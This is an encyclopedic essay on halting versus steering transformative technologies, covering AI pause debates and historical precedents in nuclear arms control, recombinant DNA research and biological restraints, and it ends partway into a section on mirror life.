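# Steering or Halting Transformative Technologies

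## The choice between halting a technology and steering it

A transformative technology is one whose effects on the economy, security or daily life would be on the scale of the industrial revolution. Nuclear energy, genetic engineering, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI) have all been candidates, and each has led scientists, governments or campaigners to ask whether anyone should develop it. Some people want to halt development, permanently or temporarily. Others want to steer it by choosing which parts come first, who builds them and under what safeguards. The dispute began with atomic energy in 1945 and in recent years has centred on AI.

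*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) distinguishes three levels of transformative AI. At the lowest level, a system could cause practically irreversible change in a single domain, such as warfare or education. At the middle level, the change would reach most important aspects of life, and one sign of it would be a broad rise in productivity. Only at the highest level would the change match that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. All three levels describe potential, because nobody can say in advance how much change a given system will cause. Anyone who wants to halt a transformative technology early therefore has to act before knowing whether it will be transformative.

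### Four responses

Relinquishment is the decision not to develop a technology or pursue a field of knowledge because the danger seems too great. The computer scientist Bill Joy called for it in 2000. A pause, or moratorium, is a temporary stop, usually until developers meet stated conditions. Pacing slows a technology's advance without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Directed development, or steering, lets the technology advance while people choose what gets built first, who builds it and which safeguards apply. Differential technology development, which speeds up protective technologies and slows risky ones, is a form of steering.

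In practice, some proposals are hard to classify. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement against superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatures. Its signatories call for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and also "strong public buy-in". As written, this is a pause, but it becomes relinquishment if the consensus never forms. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are also hard to place. They propose a treaty of unlimited duration yet seem to want someone to build superintelligence eventually, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

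One way to pace AI development is to limit the computing power that companies spend on research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes an option that would require a company to devote, for example, at least 70% of its computing power to serving customers and at least 25% to safety work that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for making the next model more capable.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued for steering AI. He called the technology's progress inexorable but held that people can still change the order in which they build things, the applications they choose and the details of the rollout: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He most wanted to bring forward interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. He also recommended export controls on chips, partly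 because a lead of one or two years over China would give democracies time for that research before they went further, so his plan for steering included some pacing. In July 2026, Amodei and employees of rival AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that restraint can include steering as well as halting, since a society can favour narrower or less autonomous systems that offer many of the same benefits. Carlsmith expects the trade-offs to be harsher than advocates of such "tool AI" tend to hope.

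### Pandora's jar and the inevitability argument

Someone almost always mentions Pandora's box in discussions of AI, as The Japan Times (2018) observed, and the image has long been a cliché. The oldest full version of the story is in Hesiod's *Works and Days*, a Greek poem from about 700 BC. Zeus, angry that Prometheus had stolen fire for humankind, sent the woman Pandora as a gift to Prometheus's brother, Epimetheus. Prometheus had warned his brother to send back any gift from Zeus, but Epimetheus accepted her and understood only when the harm was done. Pandora lifted the lid of a great storage jar (the "box" is a later mistranslation) and released toil and sickness, from which people had until then lived free. One thing stayed in the jar, which the English text of Perseids' *Works and Days* translates as "Hope" and another translator as the less comforting "Anticipation".

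Pandora's box pessimism, the view that takes its name from the story, consists of three claims:

1. Nobody can recall what a dangerous technology releases.
2. The harms will outweigh the benefits.
3. So the only safe course is never to open the box.

The third claim does not follow from the other two, because it also requires that someone be able to prevent the release. This is easy in the myth, where there is one jar in one house and Epimetheus had only to refuse a gift. It is harder when many laboratories in many countries can build the technology. The second claim is also easier to support in the myth, because Hesiod's jar holds no cures. Nuclear physics, however, produced both bombs and power stations, and whether a technology does more harm than good has to be judged on the evidence in each case.

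The inevitability argument also starts from the claim that people can't take a technology back, but it reaches the opposite conclusion. Its fullest recent statement comes from Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, an essay for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They go further than the pessimists, arguing that people can't prevent a technology's arrival either. They expect humanity to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it decides, and write that bans "will only delay the inevitable".

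Barnett and colleagues first cite simultaneous inventions. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Isolated societies also converged. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, street grids, currency and professional armies after more than 10,000 years apart. This is good evidence that inventions appear soon after their prerequisites do, but it is less relevant to what happens when governments try to prevent one. For that, Barnett and colleagues turn to failed prohibitions. Smugglers carried British machine designs abroad in the early nineteenth century despite an export ban, and American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

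Barnett and colleagues also address two awkward cases for their thesis, nuclear power and human cloning. They argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil and gas do nearly the same job, whereas nuclear weapons have no such substitute and many countries built them. Human cloning, they say, would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage, and has been feasible for only about one generation. Both replies are reasonable, but they narrow the thesis to technologies that offer a quick and overwhelming advantage which nothing else can supply. Even for those technologies, Barnett and colleagues allow that delay "may be possible", and a pause or pacing requires only delay.

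Inevitability alone is not a reason to hurry, because something certain to come can still be worth postponing. Barnett and colleagues therefore argue separately that full automation is desirable because it would bring wealth and medical cures. Someone who doubts that the benefits will be so large, or thinks they depend on careful preparation, can accept their whole account of the history of invention and still reject their advice to hurry.

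Critics have mostly attacked the determinism. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025) rejects it outright and holds that differential technology development is achievable. Writing for interest.co.nz, a member of the Applied Ethics Center at UMass Boston calls the inevitability argument misleading and describes it as the latest version of an old belief that nothing can stop an innovation once work on it begins. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, takes a middle position. It thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Amodei also accepts that nobody can stop the technology. The disagreement with Barnett and colleagues is over whether people can choose the order of development, and steering has a purpose only if they can.

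### What public understanding could change

What people know about a technology may affect how much choice there is in two ways, the first of which is through citizens. People who see a benefit may fund the research, permit a power station or field trial, and use the product. The hope that informing people will win their support often rests on the knowledge-deficit view, which holds that people oppose a technology mainly because they do not understand it. This view may be false, since a person can understand a technology well and still object to who profits from it or who carries the risk. Better knowledge can also strengthen the case for stopping. Carlsmith considers political will the main obstacle to serious restraint of AI, so he supports efforts to inform people about the danger.

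Awareness of a technology's benefits may also change how rival governments behave. Governments that see a benefit large enough for everyone may prefer sharing it to fighting over it. Bostrom describes the reverse, in which a pause that causes a recession could lead people to see the world as a "zero-sum battle" and so increase conflict. But awareness of a benefit may equally intensify competition if the winner can keep the benefit for itself. Bostrom also warns that a campaign for a pause could draw attention to the strategic importance of AI and so intensify the race to develop it.

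Carlsmith gives a numerical example in which two countries can each rush to build superintelligence or hold back, and the better choice depends on what each expects the other to do. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If you expect the rival to rush, you should probably rush too, since being first lowers the risk by ten percentage points and leaves you in charge if things go well. If you expect the rival to hold back, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, and being in charge may not be worth that.

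News coverage often describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Carlsmith's example is closer to a stag hunt, in which each side does best to cooperate if the other does, but has to trust that the other will. Carlsmith concedes that a government that does not believe in the extinction risk will rush anyway, so rivals would need to understand the dangers as well as the benefits for the second route to work.

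### A worked comparison

A small calculation shows where the parties to the dispute part ways. Let a good outcome be worth 1 and let a disaster cost 10. Careful development carries a 5% risk of disaster and careless development a 20% risk. Steering, if it works, produces the careful version, and its expected value is

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45.

A halt holds with probability *q*. If it holds, nothing happens and the value is 0. If it fails, the careless version arrives, because the careful developers have stopped and others have not. The halt is then worth

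(1 − *q*) × (0.8 − 2) = −1.2 × (1 − *q*),

which is −0.6 if the halt has an even chance of holding, and −0.06 if the chance is 95%. Steering wins in both cases. A higher risk from careful development changes the result:

| Risk with careful development | Value of steering | Value of a halt, *q* = 0.5 | Value of a halt, *q* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.45 | −0.6 | −0.06 |
| 12% | −0.32 | −0.6 | −0.06 |
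| 15% | −0.65 | −0.6 | −0.06 |

At 15%, halting is better at both values of *q*, though only narrowly at the lower one. At 12%, the better choice depends on whether the halt would hold. Below about 9% (one in eleven, with these payoffs), steering is better than even a halt that is certain to hold.

The numbers are illustrative, and no one has measured any of them for a real technology. They show that the dispute depends on three quantities: the risk that remains when people are careful, the risk when they are not, and the chance that a halt holds. The second matters because it determines how much harm a failed halt could do. Bostrom fears that a pause would push work towards "less scrupulous actors or less cooperative states", which amounts to assuming that this risk is high. If the people who carried on were just as careful as those who stopped, a failed halt would be no worse than steering,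 and a halt would be worth trying whenever steering had a negative value.

The payoffs can also be disputed. Bostrom would score a successful halt below 0, since about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes that superintelligence might remove. Carlsmith gives great weight to future generations, which would make extinction far worse than −10. The calculation also favours steering by assuming that the careful version arrives. If the attempt to steer had only an even chance of success, and the careless version came otherwise, steering would be worth −0.375 even if the careful version carried a risk of only 5%. The halt with a 95% chance of holding would then be better.

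Published estimates for AI fall on both sides of these thresholds. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project favours a verified deal between the United States and China to slow the technology down. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even with such a deal, but judged every alternative worse. His group gives such a deal a 5–20% chance of happening. This is the chance that governments would sign, whereas *q* is the chance that a ban would last, but it indicates how little political support the group expects. In comments included in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Soares describes experts as split between those who see a 2–20% chance that AI destroys civilisation and those who see 90% or more. At 2%, careful development is worth 0.78, which a halt would give up. At 90%, it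 is worth −8.9, care makes little difference, and even a halt that will probably fail is worth attempting.

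## Atomic energy: the first plan to separate dangerous from useful work, 1945 to 1970

Scientists who worked on the atomic bomb were arguing about how to control it before it was used. In June 1945 a committee of seven at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, chaired by the physicist James Franck, sent the US government a secret report. Historians remember *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) mainly for opposing a surprise attack on Japan, but it also explained why the United States could not keep the technology to itself.

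### Why secrecy would fail

The basic physics was common knowledge. British scientists knew almost as much as the Americans, the French could catch up quickly, and Soviet physicists had understood the essentials by 1940. Franck and colleagues expected the Soviets to repeat the American work within a few years, whatever the United States concealed. Trying to control the world's uranium supply would not help, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land surface and probably had some of its own. A larger stockpile would not make the United States safe, because a rival who feared being outgunned might strike first, and ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy 500 square miles of cities.

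Franck and colleagues guessed that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American lead and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Spies in the Manhattan Project had helped, so the date does not prove that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb that quickly on their own, but the spies' success gives little reason to rely on secrecy.

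Franck's committee wanted an international agreement and saw two ways to enforce it. Governments could ration uranium ore so tightly that no nation could make bombs, but this would also rule out nuclear power. Or they could allow unlimited production and account for every pound of uranium, which would permit nuclear power but require more trust. If no agreement was possible and an arms race was inevitable, the committee argued, the United States should delay the start of the race for as long as possible.

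### The Acheson-Lilienthal plan

In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada committed themselves to international control of atomic energy. The State Department asked five consultants to work out how this might function. David Lilienthal chaired the group, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. They produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee above the consultants.

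Barnard and colleagues first considered the obvious scheme, in which nations promise not to build bombs and inspectors check that they keep the promise, and unanimously rejected it. Most of the work for a power station is the same as the work for a bomb, so an inspector in a lawful plant would have to judge what its owners intended. By one estimate, a single plant for enriching uranium (raising its share of the isotope that fuels a bomb) would need 300 inspectors. They would have to watch people as well as meters, and keep track of where scientists worked. The group doubted that able people would take such a dreary job. Less able inspectors would fall behind the science, and could not search for a device whose principle they had never heard of. Rivalry would make these problems worse, since each nation's suspicion of the others would give it a reason to cheat.

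A better scheme was possible because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, so anyone who wants a bomb must start with it. Barnard and colleagues called an activity dangerous if it helped someone get the raw material, turn it into bomb fuel, or make the weapon. Much of the remaining work could use "denatured" fuel, which contains isotopes that spoil it for bombs until someone removes them.

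| Activity | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive tracers in medicine and research | Safe | They cannot contribute to a bomb |
| Small research reactors using denatured fuel | Safe | They hold too little material, of the wrong quality |
| Power reactors using denatured fuel | Safe with some supervision | Diverting the fuel to a few bombs would take two or three years |
| Mining and refining uranium | Dangerous | It supplies the raw material |
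| Enriching uranium; making and extracting plutonium | Dangerous | These produce bomb fuel |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | It shows how to make the weapon |

Under the plan, an international Atomic Development Authority would own and run all dangerous activities. Nations and companies could do the safe work under licence, leasing their fuel from the Authority. This arrangement would remove the need to judge intentions. If only the Authority could mine uranium, a mine opened by anyone else would be a "red light", whatever its owner planned to do with the ore. Because the Authority would also design reactors and explore for ore, it would attract good scientists and stay ahead of potential cheats. The plan still included inspection, but inspectors would mostly look for activity that should not exist.

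Barnard and colleagues proposed spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles among nations, so that a government that seized those on its soil would gain little over its rivals. They did not expect the Authority to defend its plants against the host country. A seizure would warn other nations, and if stocks were kept low, they would have a year or more to prepare before the offender could produce enough weapons to affect a war.

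The division between safe and dangerous was never complete. Every kilowatt from a safe reactor required about one from a dangerous reactor that made its fuel, so roughly half of all nuclear power would have stayed under the Authority's control. Barnard and colleagues also expected the line to move as knowledge grew. It moved for plutonium in 1962, when the United States successfully exploded a bomb made with plutonium it classed as reactor-grade. Denaturing has worked better for uranium. Most power stations now use uranium that is useless for bombs without further enrichment.

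### What Baruch changed and why Moscow refused

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the Authority and its control of dangerous work but added "condign" penalties for violators, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. Baruch reasoned that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate.

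Baruch also specified when the United States would stop making bombs, which the consultants had left open. Under his proposal, it would stop, and dispose of its existing bombs, only after the control system was working.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. He wanted an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and to destroy existing stocks, according to a telegram to Washington from the US ambassador in Moscow (Smith, 1946). Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes six months of debate in which neither side changed its position. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto and abstained in the vote on 31 December 1946. Its objection had some force, because the Americans would have kept their bombs and the knowledge of how to make more while the controls were being set up. The Soviet Union, meanwhile, would have had to open its territory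 and halt its own programme.

A gentler plan might have failed too. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. Franck and colleagues had believed that only mistrust prevented agreement, which would make the situation a stag hunt. But if Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did, reassurance could not have changed his mind.

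### Von Neumann's objection

The mathematician John von Neumann helped design the plutonium bomb, and by 1955 he sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission. In *Can we survive technology?* (1955), he argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". The essay first appeared in *Fortune* magazine, and Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity’s greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018) reprints most of it.

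Von Neumann argued against prohibition on four grounds. First, the branches of science depend on one another, so permanently suppressing one would eventually require suppressing them all. Second, governments can keep secret military work separate from open science for perhaps five years, which is long enough to gain a military lead but too short for a ban on a harmful technique. Third, because the forbidden technique has military value, whoever broke a ban would gain an advantage, so the ban would have to be enforced everywhere. The existence of an authority strong enough to do that would suggest that nations had already settled their conflicts. Fourth, people would accept such restraint only after the disasters it was meant to prevent, and even the Second World War had not turned them against technology.

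He would have preferred to abolish war but doubted that fear alone would achieve it. The remaining option was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", guided by patience, flexibility and intelligence.

Von Neumann's point about enforcement fits the fate of the Baruch Plan well. His claim that useful and harmful work can't be separated is weaker for atomic energy, the field he knew best, because uranium is a physical material that governments can control. He expected any such separation to break down within about a decade, but seventy years later most countries with nuclear power stations still buy their enriched uranium from abroad. His alternative, that governments should make correct decisions, is also incomplete because it doesn't tell them which decisions are correct or what would protect them after a wrong one.

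Von Neumann also thought that energy might be almost free within a few decades. Many people in the 1950s shared that hope, and it shaped what governments tried next.

### Promoting the benefits

In December 1953 President Eisenhower presented the United Nations with a plan known as Atoms for Peace. By then the Soviet Union and Britain had the bomb and the United States had tested a hydrogen device. Eisenhower suggested that the nuclear powers give part of their uranium to an international agency, which would use it in medicine, farming and electricity generation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote peaceful uses of atomic energy and to check that nobody diverted peaceful programs to weapons. It never became the fuel bank Eisenhower had described. Meanwhile the United States and other suppliers sold or gave research reactors to dozens of countries and trained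 their scientists.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, turned this into a bargain. Five states that had already tested weapons (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promised to pursue disarmament. All the others promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspection. In return they could develop nuclear energy with help from abroad.

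This was close to the arrangement that Barnard and colleagues had rejected in 1946. Nations owned the dangerous plants, and international inspectors checked how the plants were used. Some failures followed the pattern that Barnard's group had predicted. India, which never joined the treaty, took plutonium for its 1974 test from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Iraq, which had joined, ran a secret weapons programme alongside its inspected plants, and inspectors learned its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991.

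### The record on proliferation

The forecasts were nevertheless much worse than the outcome. In 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years unless the powers restricted them. In 1963 President Kennedy said there could be 15, 20 or 25 nuclear states in the 1970s. Today there are nine: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

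On the hopeful reading, restraint worked. About thirty countries run nuclear power stations, and many of them could have built bombs. Sweden, Argentina and Brazil gave up their efforts to do so. South Africa dismantled six finished weapons, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the warheads they had inherited from the Soviet Union. Bandarra (2026), in *No Consensus, Again*, credits the NPT with a central role in preventing proliferation, but notes that disarmament has gone far less well. American promises to defend allies, pressure on governments that seemed tempted, and the cost of a weapons programme also discouraged proliferation, and nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Still, most governments able to build nuclear weapons have not done so. This weakens the inevitability argument, for which Barnett and colleagues cite nuclear weapons as a technology too useful for anyone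 to hold back.

The more pessimistic reading is that promoting atomic energy spread the ability to build weapons, and that the world has been lucky so far. Besides India's reactor, supporters of this view can cite Iran, which received a research reactor from the United States in 1967. They can also cite near misses, such as the 1983 incident in which a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false.

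The long peace is weak evidence that the risk of nuclear war has been low. Rival powers have had nuclear weapons for 77 years. If the chance of nuclear war had been 0.1% in each of those years, the chance of avoiding it throughout would have been 0.999⁷⁷, or about 93%. At 1% a year it would have been 46%, and at 3% about 10%. Survival therefore rules out only very high levels of risk. The number of nuclear states is stronger evidence because it reflects decisions by dozens of governments, but it measures how far the weapons have spread, not how safely their owners manage them.

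### The treaty and arms control in 2026

The NPT now has 191 parties, but it is under strain. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the treaty's five-yearly conference ended without an agreed text for the third time in a row. Successive drafts had dropped references to a successor to the last US-Russian arms treaty and to keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. The final obstacle was a paragraph on Iran, with which the United States and Israel had gone to war in February. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament. Kimball's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) argues that governments still praise the treaty but do too little to carry it out.

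New START, which capped the long-range weapons of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without treaty limits. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. By late September the Kremlin was complaining that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but such a statement does not replace limits on warheads.

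Baruch had wanted nations to punish violators together. In practice a few states have acted alone, as Israel did when it bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. The attacks on Iran may have strengthened the case there for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes as openly debated. On 23 November, *Fars* (2026), in the Russian parliament's newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta, quoted the head of the Iranian parliament's security committee as ready to pass an exit law quickly once the leadership decided. A member needs to give only three months' notice to leave. North Korea, the only country to have announced its withdrawal, did so in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

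## Research moratoria and bans, from recombinant DNA to mirror life, 1974 to 2026

Governments began to negotiate over atomic energy only after the bomb existed. In 1974 a group of biologists tried to act earlier by stopping some of their own experiments before anyone had been harmed, when nobody knew whether the danger was real.

### The recombinant DNA pause

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined from different organisms. In 1973 the Californian scientists Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that bacteria would copy such DNA as they multiplied. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria infected someone.

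The US National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee on the hazards. Its eleven members, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter in *Science* in July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues). They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria. The committee meant the pause to be temporary and called for an international meeting to decide what to do next.

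Many scientists protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The field's small size helped. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that only "a very tiny number of people" did this kind of work then.

About 150 scientists, joined by lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar on the Californian coast from 24 to 27 February 1975. Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to lift the pause without new rules. Most of the others preferred to replace it with precautions that grew stricter as the risk rose. The organisers set these out in the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975):

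| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Ordinary good laboratory practice |
| Low | Putting DNA from cold-blooded animals into bacteria | Restricted access; safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals, birds or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, and weakened host bacteria |
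| High | Work that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers, and treatment of all waste and exhaust air |

The biologist Sydney Brenner championed the use of weakened bacteria at the meeting. If researchers used a strain that could not survive outside the laboratory, a spill would matter much less. The participants still ruled out a few experiments, such as those using DNA from the most dangerous germs.

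In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this scheme into detailed guidelines, with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. The guidelines bound only scientists with federal grants, though companies mostly followed them too. Some local politicians wanted stricter limits, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for about seven months. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none.

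The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Scientists were impatient and companies were interested, but there was also new evidence. In 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* had lost the ability to settle in the gut and was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. To test the original fear, NIH researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into the bacteria and fed them to mice, which did not become infected.

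### What the pause cost

The pause itself delayed two types of experiment by seven months. The guidelines probably held research back more. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to put the human insulin gene into bacteria had no suitable high-containment room at home, so it had to fly to a British military laboratory, where the work failed. The company Genentech and its partners succeeded first by building the gene from chemicals, because the guidelines restricted synthetic DNA less than DNA from human tissue. In 1982 American regulators approved the resulting insulin, the first medicine made with recombinant DNA.

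Delaying recombinant insulin by a few months caused few deaths, because people with diabetes could use insulin from pigs and cows. A delay to recombinant growth hormone could have done more harm. Until the recombinant version arrived in 1985, doctors used hormone taken from human corpses, and contaminated batches gave some patients a fatal brain disease. In France more than 100 people died, most of them infected between about 1983 and 1985. Nobody can show that the pause delayed the safer hormone, but if it did, the delay contributed to some of these deaths. The benefits of a new technology are hard to count in advance. In 1975 the Asilomar organisers reported that recombinant DNA had no practical applications yet, but that there was good reason to expect some.

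### A narrow agenda

Critics complain more about the subjects Asilomar left out than about its cost. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch (2025), pointed out that the organisers excluded human genetic engineering and deliberate misuse and concentrated on laboratory safety, "on the means, not the ends". This narrow focus made agreement possible in four days, because biologists could settle how well a safety cabinet works but had no special authority on whether anyone should redesign human beings. It also meant that the people who wanted to do the research chose which of its dangers to consider.

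For the fiftieth anniversary, in February 2025, the organisers tried to broaden the meeting. They brought together 300 people from six continents, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, and put weapons, artificial intelligence and the release of engineered organisms on the agenda. But one invited participant wrote, in an account published by GMWatch, that most of those present effectively worked in biotechnology. The meeting produced 27 statements, each of which needed at least 30 backers. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* calls them "entreaties", and they are much weaker than the rules of 1975. Imperiale doubts that anyone could repeat the original meeting, because the tools have become cheap and widely available.

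### The Collingridge dilemma

Five years after Asilomar, the British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The social control of technology* (1980) and called it the dilemma of control. A technology is easy to change while it is young, but people do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so embedded in industry and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive.

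He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem, and instead recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people would discover a mistake quickly and could undo it cheaply. That favours small units, short lead times and keeping alternatives available. Because this advice does not depend on predicting the future correctly, it partly fills the gap in von Neumann's advice to make small, correct decisions.

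Asilomar passes Collingridge's test on laboratory safety. The scientists acted in ignorance, but they chose rules that they could loosen or tighten as results came in, and within a few years they found that the rules were too strict. Using weakened bacteria applied the same principle to the experiments by making accidents less dangerous. Collingridge's dilemma still held for the issues the organisers left off the agenda. By the time the public began to argue about gene patents and who should control engineered crops, companies had invested heavily in both.

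Keeping choices reversible can also require a ban. If an experiment might do irreparable damage, banning it is the reversible choice, because a society can lift the ban later.

### Five later restraints

Later bans and pauses differ in how many people could break them and in how likely anyone was to notice.

| Restraint | What it stops | Who could defect | How defection would show | Did it hold? |
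|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Making and storing germ weapons | Any government with a laboratory | Accidents, spies, informers | No, in the Soviet Union |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Production of ozone-depleting chemicals | Chemical companies | Measurements of the air | Yes, after one large breach |
| Laws and norms against heritable gene editing | Pregnancies from edited embryos | A skilled fertility clinic | Publications, births, talk | Mostly |
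| US funding pause, 2014 to 2017 | Federal money for making certain viruses more dangerous | Private and foreign laboratories | Grant reports, publications | Yes, within its narrow scope |
| Opposition to mirror life, since 2024 | Building mirror-image bacteria | A rich state or institution | Few early signs | Not yet tested |

President Nixon gave up American germ weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union signed it, then set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people on germ weapons. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and many Western scientists believed them. A senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, after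 almost two decades of violations. Governments tried to add an inspection system to the convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001, and *BWC Article X* (2025) confirms that it still has none.

Cheating on the Montreal Protocol is harder to hide, because the banned gases mix into air that anyone can sample. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of these gases, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined and paid poorer countries to switch to substitutes, so governments had reasons to join as well as to comply.

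In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to resist HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Leading researchers called for a global moratorium, but many countries already had laws against pregnancies with edited embryos, and China tightened its own. The world learned of the twins because he wanted recognition, and a clinic that kept its work secret might have escaped notice for years. In 2025 at least two American companies set out to research embryo editing, so the norm against such pregnancies is under some commercial pressure.

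In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. It ended the pause in December 2017, when it had a system for reviewing proposals case by case. The government could enforce the pause easily because it only had to withhold money, but it could not stop work that others paid for. It also relied on scientists to report their results. In 2021 the NIH told Congress that one grantee, EcoHealth Alliance, had failed to report promptly that an altered bat coronavirus made mice sicker than the original virus. In May 2025 President Trump again suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials wrote a stricter policy, which they failed to do within his 120-day deadline.

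### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that doing so could be possible in 10 to 30 years.

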